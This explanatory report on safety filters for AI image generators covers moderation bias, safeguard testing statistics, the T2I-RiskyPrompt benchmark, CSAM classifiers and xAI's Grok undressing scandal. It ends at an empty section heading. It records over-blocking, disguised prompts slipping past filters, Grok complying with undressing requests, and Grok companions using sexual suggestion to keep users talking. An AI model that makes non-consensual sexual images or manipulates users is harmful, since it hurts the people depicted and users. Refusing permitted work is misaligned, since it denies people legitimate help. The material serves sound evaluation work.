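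Commercial chatbots may have shared the bias against women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites audits in which ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash moderated content about women more strictly than content about men, and sexual content more strictly than violence. But newer image moderation models err in different directions. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), Zawadzka and Głomb used photographs from one of the same collections to test models that explain their decisions in words. Two were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. A provider that replaces an old classifier with a newer model therefore has to measure the bias again.

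Filters can also mistake bare skin for sexual content in medical and artistic pictures. A Microsoft algorithm rated a photograph of a pregnant woman's belly as sexually suggestive with 90 percent confidence, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Guardian investigation. The investigation also found errors with pictures of women having medical examinations. An image generator that used a similar check could block a midwife's request for a leaflet illustration.

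*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports tests of three classifiers on a large collection of painted nudes. All three passed 1,921 of the works, and all three flagged 81 as unsafe. Zinaida Serebriakova painted 11 of those 81, more than any other artist. These tests used existing pictures, so they show how the classifiers err but not how often a chatbot refuses a request for an oil painting of a nude.

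The evidence about LGBTQ subjects is older and more limited. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's filter blacked out pictures for prompts about transgender people more often than for any other identity. DALL·E 2 refused some requests for portraits of a smiling person stroking a dog when the prompt included "transgender", "trans" or "cisgender". The refusals for "cisgender" suggest that the filter reacted to words about gender identity in general.

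*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes work with queer artists. One artist asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of "intimacy" 24 times, and the system refused five times. The artist laid the other 19 pictures over a photograph of two men kissing, so that the kiss showed only through the gaps. The resulting image is an effective criticism of the pictures DALL·E 3 made, but it does not show that the filter treated gay couples differently, because the prompt did not mention them.

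Filters can also treat whole regions differently. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of cultural subjects, reports that DALL·E 3 produced 97.6 percent of the requested pictures of food and 94.8 percent of those of architecture, but only 33.5 percent of those in the category "People". Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 98.8 percent of the pictures in that category. DALL·E 3's ban on public figures may account for some of its missing pictures.

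Urman and colleagues tested 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room" and "an opposition politician". They submitted each in English without naming a place, then translated it and added a country or region, using 31 combinations of language and place. DALL·E 3 completely refused only 152 of the 8,960 prompts, or 1.7 percent. Nearly all the refusals concerned politics, and their distribution was very uneven.

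| Language and place | Political requests that DALL·E 3 refused |
|---|---|
| Chinese, mainland China | 72% |
| Chinese, Taiwan | 66% |
| Ukrainian, Ukraine | 52% |
| Russian, Russia | 50% |
| English, four English-speaking contexts | under 17% each |

Taiwan's place near the top suggests the filter was not just avoiding pictures of authoritarian governments. The researchers changed the language and the place name together, so either could have caused the refusals. DALL·E 3 translated everything into English before drawing, and a check on the translated prompt might have reacted to the name alone.

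The later systems in the study did better. GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most 20 percent of the prompts on any subject and showed no large differences between places. Imagen 4 generated an image for every prompt, including the political ones about China and Taiwan.

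## How safeguards are tested

Urman and colleagues could see only whether DALL·E 3 returned a picture. A developer can also see which check stopped a request and look at pictures that users never received, so its own tests can reveal much more than those run by outsiders. But the developer also chooses the prompts, the grading rules and which results to publish.

### From a written policy to a failure rate

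A test of safeguards begins with a list of things the system should prevent. For its September 2026 test of Images 2.5, OpenAI used eight policy areas, such as hate, self-harm and extremism, and a ninth group for rarer cases such as religious satire. If the list differs from the developer's own rules, a system can fail the test by following those rules. For example, T2I-RiskyPrompt, a public test set by Zhang and colleagues, has a category for political figures, but OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw adult politicians.

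In red teaming, people try whatever prompts they think might work and change their approach after each refusal, as a determined user would. They can find weaknesses that nobody had thought to list. But their success rate depends on their skill and patience, so a rise from one year to the next may mean only that the company hired better red teamers. A fixed set of prompts, which a program submits automatically, allows a fairer comparison between two systems. Fixed sets become less useful with age, however, because a developer that repairs every failure on a known set will score better each time, even if the system has new weaknesses elsewhere.

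Testers then run the prompts through the whole product rather than the image generator or a single check alone, because the chat model rewrites prompts and one check may stop violations that another misses.

A person or an AI grader then judges each picture. People can judge pictures that require expertise, as the bioweapons expert did with infographics from Images 2.0. For thousands of pictures, OpenAI uses an AI grader, such as the one that judged each picture from Images 2.0 ten times. Repetition reduces random errors but not systematic ones, so a grader that does not recognise an obscure extremist symbol will probably miss it all ten times.

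Even occasional grading errors matter when violations are rare. Suppose a system shows 2,400 pictures in response to hostile prompts, and 30 of them are violations. If the grader wrongly labels 1 percent of the acceptable pictures as violations, it adds about 24 to the count and nearly doubles the measured rate.

Testers also have to report how uncertain the rate is. The developer of *ncii guard v02*, a classifier for text requests for non-consensual intimate images, tested it on only 70 such requests. It caught about five in six, but with so few examples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 90 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The classifier also did much worse than its average on the most difficult group of requests, missing half of them.

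### The Images 2.5 test

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, on the same prompts. It designed the prompts to produce violations, so the results do not measure how often ordinary users see forbidden images.

| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
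| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The card does not give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a set of about 3,100. If that is right, Images 2.0 showed about 51 unsafe pictures, Flare 44 and Sunburst 34. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the unsafe pictures shown, although Sunburst showed a third fewer than Images 2.0.

OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which suits a comparison of two systems on the same prompts. The test ignores every prompt on which both systems failed or both succeeded, because those prompts do not help to tell the systems apart. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the old system showed an unsafe picture, and c the number on which only the new one did. If the two systems were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to count against one as against the other, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability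 of a split at least as uneven as the real one:

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. Suppose the old system alone failed on 8 prompts and the new one alone failed on 2. Then p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024, or about 0.11. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so even a split of 8 to 2 would not be significant.

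OpenAI does not publish b, the number of prompts on which only Images 2.0 failed, or c, the number on which only Sunburst failed, but its result limits what they can be. If Sunburst had failed only on prompts where Images 2.0 also failed, b would be about 17, c would be 0, and the improvement would be statistically significant, with p at about 0.00002. If the two systems had no failures in common, b would be 51, c would be 34 and p would be about 0.08. For the difference to miss significance, at least about 25 of Sunburst's 34 failures must have come from prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely. Either the new version has new weaknesses, or which hostile prompts succeed depends largely on chance. OpenAI could find out by running every prompt several times.

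The difference between the two versions is not statistically significant, but one may still be safer than the other. The figures are compatible with both no improvement and a drop of about one percentage point in the failure rate. If the two versions rarely fail on the same prompts, OpenAI would need to test about 7,000 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1.64 to 1.09 percent.

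OpenAI concludes that Images 2.5 generally performs "on par with or better than" its predecessor and notes that the minor regressions are not statistically significant. By the same standard, OpenAI has not established the improvement on unsafe pictures either.

The increase in safe pictures and the fall in blocks are better supported. Both changes were significant overall for both new versions. OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons. Twelve of the 60 had p-values below 0.05, whereas about three would by chance if nothing had changed. The twelve include some changes counted twice, because a prompt that is no longer blocked usually produces a safe picture, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall result.

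Results for single categories are much less certain. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, with Images 2.0 failing on one and the new versions on none. A system with no failures in 39 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 7 percent. Both new versions did slightly worse than Images 2.0 on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, with failure rates of 2.86 and 3.27 percent compared with 2.45 percent. The difference is probably one or two failures in about 245 prompts.

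### Why OpenAI's cards cannot be compared

OpenAI's April 2026 card implies that Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 0.87 percent of hostile prompts in standard mode, but the September card puts the figure at 1.64 percent. The side-by-side test points to a fall in risk with Sunburst, from 1.64 to 1.09 percent, whereas comparing the main figure from each card would suggest a rise from 0.87 to 1.09 percent.

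OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. It may have used different prompts or a stricter grader, or changed the safeguards between the tests. The two prompt sets seem to be about the same size, so they could be the same set. A failure rate on hostile prompts means little unless it is compared with another rate from the same test.

The April figures for thinking mode need further caution, because the 6,944 pictures came from repeated runs of the same 3,112 prompts. Two pictures from one prompt are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than two pictures from different prompts. A confidence interval that treated all 6,944 as independent would be too narrow.

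Neither card reports an over-blocking rate. This matters because a system that refused every request would show no unsafe pictures and get a perfect score in the last column of the Images 2.5 results. The shift from blocks to safe pictures is encouraging, but every prompt in the test was hostile, so the results cannot show whether the system would give a nurse a diagram of a wound when she needs one.

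OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 and published another card for it. The summary on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but does not mention over-blocking.

### A benchmark that anyone can run

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's test without its prompts, but the prompts in the T2I-RiskyPrompt dataset are public. Zhang and colleagues based the dataset's categories on the usage policies of seven companies and image services. The six main categories are pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content, which are divided into 14 subcategories.

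The researchers collected 12,251 prompts, some from earlier datasets and some from GPT-4o, which also rewrote them all in a more uniform style. They removed near-duplicates and checked the category of each prompt by hand. They then kept only the 6,432 prompts that produced the intended violation in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another open-weight model, and recorded which visible element made each picture a violation.

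A prompt counts as a failure if either of its two pictures is a violation, so failure rates are higher than in a test with one picture. If each picture had an independent 50 percent chance of being a violation, 75 percent of prompts would count as failures. An AI grader checks for the specific element that people recorded for that prompt, and it is right 91.8 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to measure a model that fails on most prompts, but not one that fails on about 1 percent.

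The eight open models failed on 77.4 percent (PixArt-alpha) to 92.3 percent (Stable Diffusion 3) of prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier, probably because they follow complicated instructions better. The selection of prompts inflates Stable Diffusion 3's result, but HiDream, a capable model that was not used to select the prompts, failed on 90.3 percent. The conclusion is therefore probably right for models without effective safeguards.

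The researchers also added filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced a violation.

| Filter | Average of 14 subcategories | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Cartoon characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Word list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| Text classifier | 24.7% | 1.3% | 26.1% | 58.8% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 82.3% |
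| Q16, a broader image classifier | 51.0% | 83.4% | 18.0% | 79.0% |
| All four | 8.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 3.0% |

The average for the text classifier comes from its 14 separate results. The paper prints 17.0 percent, which does not match them.

The two image classifiers failed on different subjects, so a test with only pornographic prompts would have made one look good and the other useless. The word list did best of the single filters, but Zhang and colleagues wrote it for these categories, and the benchmark contains no harmless prompts that it could wrongly block. Failure rates rose when they disguised the prompts, and some disguised prompts got past all four filters combined.

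Zhang and colleagues also infer that violations are easier to recognise in a prompt than in a picture. That may be true of clearly worded prompts and older image classifiers, but in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image check caught more violations than the prompt check. T2I-RiskyPrompt tested only open models, so it does not settle the question for current chatbots. Developers can also train their filters on a public benchmark, which makes later scores on it harder to trust.

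### Live products and real traffic

Outside auditors test live chatbots to see what users get. AI Forensics found that Grok's checks on X differed from those on Grok's own website and app, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed. Researchers also test live chatbots to see whether they will make false election pictures.

Auditors have much less control than developers, though. The provider can change a filter halfway through an audit, or close the auditors' accounts for making forbidden requests. Auditors usually cannot tell which check blocked a request, or whether the blocked picture would have been harmful. Tests with hostile prompts, whether run by auditors or developers, also do not measure how often violations happen in everyday use.

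To estimate how many violating pictures reach users, the provider has to sample real traffic. If one in 10,000 displayed pictures were a violation, people would have to review 30,000 random pictures to find about three, and the pictures might include private photographs. Reviewing only the pictures that a filter flagged takes much less work, but it measures the filter's precision and not its recall, because it leaves out everything the filter missed. As a compromise, the provider can sample more of the pictures that scored just below the cut-off, then give each one less weight in the final estimate.

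Google and xAI have disclosed too little for outsiders to compare their filters with OpenAI's. Even if both published failure rates, a fair comparison would require testing all three filters with the same prompts and grader.

### Testing for child abuse images

For most categories, a red teamer who gets a forbidden picture can save it, show it to colleagues and use it to improve the filter. With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a successful test may itself be a crime, because the tester has made and possesses an illegal image. A developer can safely test whether the prompt check refuses a written request, but this does not show what the generator would draw if the check failed. The developer can also test separately whether the generator can draw adult nudity and clothed children, and infer the risk that it could combine them.

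OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but its published results for Images 2.5 have no separate category for these.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a change to the Crime and Policing Bill that would make it legal for authorised testers, such as AI developers and child protection organisations, to test directly whether a model can produce child abuse images. The proposal did not require developers to run these tests. British authorisation would not protect testers from prosecution in other countries.

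The law also makes it hard to evaluate classifiers that detect abuse images. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a classifier for new abuse material. Some developers train on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator to avoid using illegal data. The second approach can miss an image if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. Customers usually cannot find out which approach a product uses, so they do not know what it is likely to miss.

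François and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC keep a secure collection of verified abuse images. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive the results without seeing the images. This would allow the first fair comparisons between products. This testing would not show whether an image generator can make new abuse images, since the collection would contain only existing ones.

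People often object to publishing such results because offenders could use them. François and colleagues answer that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that safety should not depend on secrecy. This answer is convincing for overall error rates, which are much less useful to an offender than to a company choosing a classifier. It would be less convincing for detailed examples of missed images.

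OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own CSAM classifier on 16 November. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. The card includes the trade-off between precision and recall, and results by the children's estimated age, race and sex.

The main signal detected 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abuse image tagged "Black" as one from another group. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap in practice depends on how well the test set matches real cases, and that American racial categories do not measure skin tone. They expect other classifiers to have similar biases, but nobody can check this unless the developers of those classifiers release comparable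 figures.

OpenAI also reported results from companies that tried the classifier early, as Newsroom America describes, but these measure different things:

- At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is a measure of precision, and it gives no indication of how much the classifier missed.
- SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that it detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall for one type of material, without a rate of false alarms.
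- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That figure depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier.

OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to organisations it approves. Applicants must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). This condition is sensible for such sensitive material, but it keeps out most researchers who might want to repeat OpenAI's tests. ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, provides free software for reviewing and reporting pictures, and OpenAI made the classifier available through it at launch. ROOST's founding president, Camille François, is one of the co-authors who praised OpenAI's card with Rodriguez, so that praise was not entirely independent.

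## User demand and competition between providers

A provider that measures its filters well still has to decide how strict to make them while competing for users. Most people who make images with chatbots seem to care more about image quality than permissive rules. A smaller group wants sexual content enough to choose a chatbot for it, and xAI appears to depend on that group far more than its rivals do.

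### How many pictures people make

When ChatGPT gained its new image generator in March 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). Orosz (2025) reports in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* that about 100 million new users signed up that week. At the peak, one million people registered per hour, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*.

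Google's Nano Banana image models were similarly successful. According to 9to5Google (2025), Google credited them with bringing 23 million new users to the Gemini app by September 2025. People had made more than 50 billion images with them by May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). In August 2026, Google said Gemini was generating more than 150 million images a day, or about 1.05 billion a week. OpenAI reported more than 3 billion a week in September, including images made through its service for developers.

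xAI announced in February 2026 that users of Grok Imagine had created about 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, TechSpot (2026) reported. Blockchain News, a weaker source, gave a figure of 5.5 billion images for a 30-day period ending in late January. SpaceX counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Together these figures imply about 47 images and 11 videos a month for each Grok user, compared with four or five images for each of Gemini's roughly one billion users.

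The comparison is crude because the figures come from different months, and a product that makes several pictures per request will look busier than one that makes only one. But a tenfold gap would be hard to explain by differences in counting alone. Grok probably has fewer users, but each makes many more pictures.

### Better pictures or fewer refusals

The surge in ChatGPT sign-ups in 2025 does not show whether people wanted a better image generator or looser rules, because OpenAI introduced both on the same day. Many of the sign-ups came from a trend for redrawing personal photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, which required a model that could do this convincingly and a policy that allowed it.

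Later growth is easier to interpret. When OpenAI launched Images 2.5 in September 2026, it advertised sharper detail, more precise editing, waits up to 50 percent shorter, poster templates and a way to share the prompt behind a picture, but not fewer refusals. The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio* reports that Adobe had already put one of the new models into Firefly, its design product, and argues that the most valuable commercial use is placing a real person or product in a new scene. Advertisers who need consistent pictures of the same product have little use for a setting that allows nudity.

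OpenAI and Google both grew without needing pornography. OpenAI's weekly total rose from about 700 million images in the launch week of March 2025 to more than 3 billion in September 2026, although ChatGPT still blocked most requests for sexual pictures. Google also grew despite heavy filtering. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for about a fifth of the harmless requests in Dai and colleagues' test of stereotypes, yet people made their first billion images with it in nearly half the time that the original Nano Banana took. Those test requests were unusual, so most of Google's customers may rarely have met a refusal.

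By contrast, two unnamed recent xAI employees estimated that pornographic pictures and videos, adult role-play chats and other sexual uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic, according to a report in The Information quoted by Gruber (2026). The estimate covers text as well as pictures, and it measures traffic rather than customers, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. It also does not separate depictions of invented adults from those of real people who never agreed to appear. But the estimate fits the heavy use per person. It also fits a detail from the same reporting, cited by Herald Business, that even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude imagery, apparently because it was cheaper.

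Loose filters seem most valuable to a company that is behind its competitors. OpenAI and Google can win most users with better pictures. A rival with a weaker product can offer images they refuse to make, and will attract the people who want those images most.

### What xAI did to raise use

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes how xAI moved towards sexual content in 2025. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. In the spring, xAI asked the staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and violent material. Musk left his government post in May and was then constantly at xAI's offices. In meetings he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to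 Grok.

xAI also changed what it taught the model. It had originally told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer, one person who worked on the image generator had heard that labelling AI-made nudes was acceptable. The same person often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. That is one worker's impression of the requests that happened to reach them, and nobody should treat it as a measured failure rate.

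The documents are stronger evidence than the recollections. Siddiqui and colleagues verified instructions for Grok's AI companions, chat characters with names and personalities, to use emotion and sexual suggestion to keep people talking. Together with the waiver, the instructions make it very likely that xAI deliberately used sexual content to hold users' attention. They do not establish that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to undress real people, although safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three members, two people told the Post.

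Gülen (2026) writes in *EU and UK eye investigations into X over Grok's lack of safeguards* that CNN reported Musk had personally intervened to block safeguards on Grok's image generation. Gülen does not say which safeguards were involved or when this happened, so it is hard to tell whether Musk rejected a check that would have stopped the later abuse or objected to filters in general.

Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. In public, Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixes the fault when hostile prompts lead to something unexpected. X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk and X thus blamed users, but did not say whether xAI had loosened its checks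 to attract them. If Grok did comply with most undressing requests in 2025, hostile prompting was not the main problem.

Grok's popularity rose during the scandal. Its app averaged 72 percent more daily downloads between 1 and 19 January 2026 than in the same period of December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited in the Post's investigation. The app had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps, but it rose into the top ten. Some people presumably came to make sexual pictures. Others may have come because Grok was in the news every day or because Musk was promoting it. Download counts don't show why people installed the app or whether they kept using it.

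### What loose filters cost the company

Musk's AI business increased its revenue from X and Grok subscriptions by $365 million in 2025 and its advertising revenue by $116 million, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Grok had 6.3 million paid subscribers at the end of March 2026. These totals combine image generation with everything else subscribers get, so they cannot show how much money the looser rules bring in.

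SpaceX acknowledged to investors, before it first sold shares to the public in 2026, that features such as the "spicy" setting increase the risk of explicit and non-consensual images. In the same document, its *S-1/A* (an amended version of the required filing), it warned of lawsuits, a backlash from advertisers, and removal from Apple's and Google's app stores. The Jerusalem Post points out that American law requires companies to list such risks whether or not they expect them to occur. But SpaceX also stated that it had already lost access to certain markets.

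The legal costs of Grok's pictures are easy to exaggerate because nobody outside SpaceX can tell how much of the money it has set aside for litigation relates to them. As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, some of which could come from complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) attributed the whole sum, converted to more than €460 million, to Grok. In its first quarterly report, in August 2026, SpaceX reported a lower figure, $354 million, for losses it considered probable and could reasonably estimate, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The company's legal costs also arise from disputes over privacy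 and intellectual property, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026).

Even the full $354 million would be a modest cost for SpaceX, xAI's new owner. It equals about 43 percent of the $818 million that X and xAI together brought in during the first quarter of 2026, but only 2 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, based on revenue figures in Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The penalty would have hurt xAI as a separate company, but it may do little to change SpaceX's behaviour.

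Companies also face problems other than legal expenses. Some engineers left xAI after it assigned them to build a sexualised AI companion instead of technical projects, Herald Business reports. Looser rules also make filtering harder. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company without a firm line against unpleasant content has more grey areas to deal with. Some xAI workers said they had come across AI-generated CSAM in their work.

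But competition does not always push providers towards looser rules. Grok's troubles alarmed investors in other companies, and that was reportedly one reason OpenAI shelved its adult mode.

### Would a refused user simply go elsewhere?

People who favour looser filters sometimes make the displacement argument. They say a refusal loses the provider a customer without protecting anyone, because the user will get the same picture from an open-weight model or an app made for undressing photographs.

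How much harm a refusal prevents depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of refused users who obtain a picture elsewhere, and let h be the harm that picture does compared with the one the chatbot would have made. The share of harm prevented is

1 − s × h

If 40 percent of refused users succeed elsewhere (s = 0.4) and their pictures do half as much harm (h = 0.5), refusals prevent 1 − s × h, or 80 percent, of the harm. Refusals prevent no harm only if s × h reaches 1, for example because every refused user obtains an equally harmful picture. The product could exceed 1, since a tool without a filter may make a more explicit picture than the chatbot would have.

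The best available evidence on user demand comes from the surge in Grok's pictures on X at the start of 2026. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted the pictures that Grok posted publicly. It posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of the later pictures were sexualised images of women, nearly six times the number of all Grok's pictures in the first period.

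Undressing tools were available in both periods, yet Conger and colleagues found that Grok's output in those few days surpassed the collections of sexualised fakes on other websites. This suggests that Grok did not just take users from other tools, which would have added little to the total. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fakes, held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more effort than a still picture, so that figure is not directly comparable with Grok's output, but the gap is large. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) also reported that X had become a top site for such images.

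Many of these users would probably not have looked for another tool. Some may not have thought of making such a picture until they saw others doing it. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier undressing tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Running an open-weight model takes a suitable computer and some patience, and people who want an undressing app have to find one and perhaps pay for it. On X, users only had to reply to a photograph, which was free at first.

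Price also matters. The number of pictures fell considerably after X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. If customers did turn to Grok's coding model for pornography because it was cheaper, they accepted an unsuitable tool to save money. Some people that sensitive to price will not replace a free chatbot with a paid app.

There is also evidence that the restrictions displaced demand, though mostly to other options within Grok. Some of those who lost access on X may have moved to Grok's own website and app, which X's restrictions did not at first cover, and this would also help to explain the rise in downloads. The fall in public posts therefore overstates the fall in all such pictures. When Grok began to ignore most requests for bikinis, it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities still accessible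 on Grok's website, while guides to getting round the restrictions circulated publicly, Clubic reported.

A better test than counting Grok's public posts would be to compare the number of visits to undressing sites before and after 8 January, or to follow the same users from one service to another.

Displacement can also make a picture less harmful, which lowers h. Much of the abuse on X humiliated women in public, with the pictures appearing underneath their own photographs. A person who makes a similar picture of a woman in a private app still violates her privacy, but must take another step to show it to her friends and colleagues.

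The argument is therefore a weak defence of loose filters for non-consensual images, where refusing deters casual abusers and barely inconveniences legitimate users. It is better at explaining what worries providers. If a chatbot refuses to make a birthday card, the user loses a few minutes by switching to another, while the first provider may lose a subscriber. Because easy switching makes over-blocking less harmful to the public but more harmful to the company, a provider has reason to loosen its filters further than users' losses alone would justify.

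### Paywalls as a safeguard

Requiring payment can reduce abuse. It links requests to a payment method, which makes offenders easier to identify and ban, and it discourages people who would make an abusive picture only if it were free.

A paywall blocks requests from people who don't pay, whether or not the requests break the rules. In March 2026, about 5 percent of Grok users were paid subscribers. As a hypothetical example, a paywall would let through 5 percent of harmless requests but 20 percent of violations if people who want forbidden pictures were more willing to pay.

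| | Free access | Paying users only |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed requests | 9,900 | 495 |
| Violations | 100 | 20 |
| Violations as a share of requests | 1.0% | 3.9% |

The paywall would stop 80 violations and 9,405 allowed requests, so less than 1 percent of the requests it blocked would be violations. The remaining users would also be nearly four times as likely to ask for something forbidden as users were before the paywall. If users who make forbidden requests were as willing to pay as other users, violations would stay at 1 percent of requests, but the paywall would still block 99 harmless requests for every violation.

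Critics of X's decision objected mainly to the company making money from the feature. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, called putting the feature behind a paywall instead of removing it "a business model that puts profits ahead of kids' safety". The criticism is fair when the provider doesn't fix the underlying fault. Once people subscribe to make sexual pictures, every later improvement to the filter could lead them to cancel, so the provider earns more by delaying it.

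A paywall is easier to defend as an emergency measure, because a provider can introduce it within hours while engineers repair the filters. Its value as a deterrent depends on whether the provider bans offenders and reports crimes. A provider could instead verify users' identities without charging them, which would keep most of the deterrent without letting the provider profit from abuse. But it would then hold identity records for millions of people who only wanted to make harmless images.

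## Chatbots connected to a live social network

Only the person who asks ChatGPT for a picture sees the result, and that person decides whether to publish it. On X, Grok can post an altered photograph itself, directly beneath the original. Grok also searches X when preparing answers, so a false post can affect its answers within minutes. Checking requests and pictures individually does little about either problem.

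### From a question to a public reply

If someone asks Grok whether a bridge collapsed this morning, the model has to look for recent reports because its training data can't answer the question. xAI's developer guide *X Search* describes four functions the model can use: searching posts by keyword, searching them by meaning, finding accounts, and fetching a post along with its replies and the posts it answers. The model decides which functions to use and how often. The posts it fetches are added to its context, the text it works from, and it then writes an answer with citations. The @grok account that replies to people on X may work somewhat differently.

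Keyword search results are sorted by "Top" or "Latest", not by accuracy. Developers can exclude up to 20 accounts from the search, such as those of known hoaxers, but the model can still retrieve their posts when it fetches a whole thread. Unless the developer changes the default setting, the model does not look at pictures in the posts it finds, so it may answer a question about a viral photograph from what people wrote about it.

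Training on posts changes the model and can affect all its later answers, whereas a post retrieved by search affects only the answer that uses it. Public posts on X can be used for both. According to X, users can opt out of training in their settings, but they have to make their accounts private to keep their posts out of Grok's answers. The difference also matters for safety, because a developer can clean a training set before using it but cannot review posts that haven't been written yet.

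Since March 2025, X users have been able to bring Grok into any public conversation by tagging its account. Assistants on other social networks mostly answer in private. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from the first three months. About 80 percent of the requests were replies in existing conversations. People most often wanted information (36.6 percent) or asked Grok to verify something (17.8 percent). Half of Grok's replies came within 2.68 minutes.

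### Other people's photographs

Users can also tag Grok in requests for pictures. Bobek and colleagues classified 0.4 percent of requests as harassment, and one of their examples is a request for Grok to change a person's appearance in an unflattering way. X later made editing easier by adding an edit button in December 2025 to pictures on the network, including other people's. Grok's edits appeared as replies, and the original poster could not opt out and received no notification, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Some artists discussed deleting their work from X, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025).

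80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) points out that anyone could already save a picture and upload it to another generator. X's AI image-editing button reduced this to one click. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that Grok, unlike other AI bots, also had a built-in distribution system. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) reported many complaints about sexualised pictures of women and children after the button appeared.

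ChatGPT also uses live material when the thinking mode of Images 2.0 searches the web. But OpenAI checks each picture for policy violations, though not for factual errors, and then shows it only to the person who asked for it. If the model copied the wrong opening hours from a web page onto a poster for a polling station, the poster would probably pass the checks. The user would at least have a chance to notice the mistake before anyone else saw the poster, which isn't possible when Grok replies in public.

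### What live access is good for

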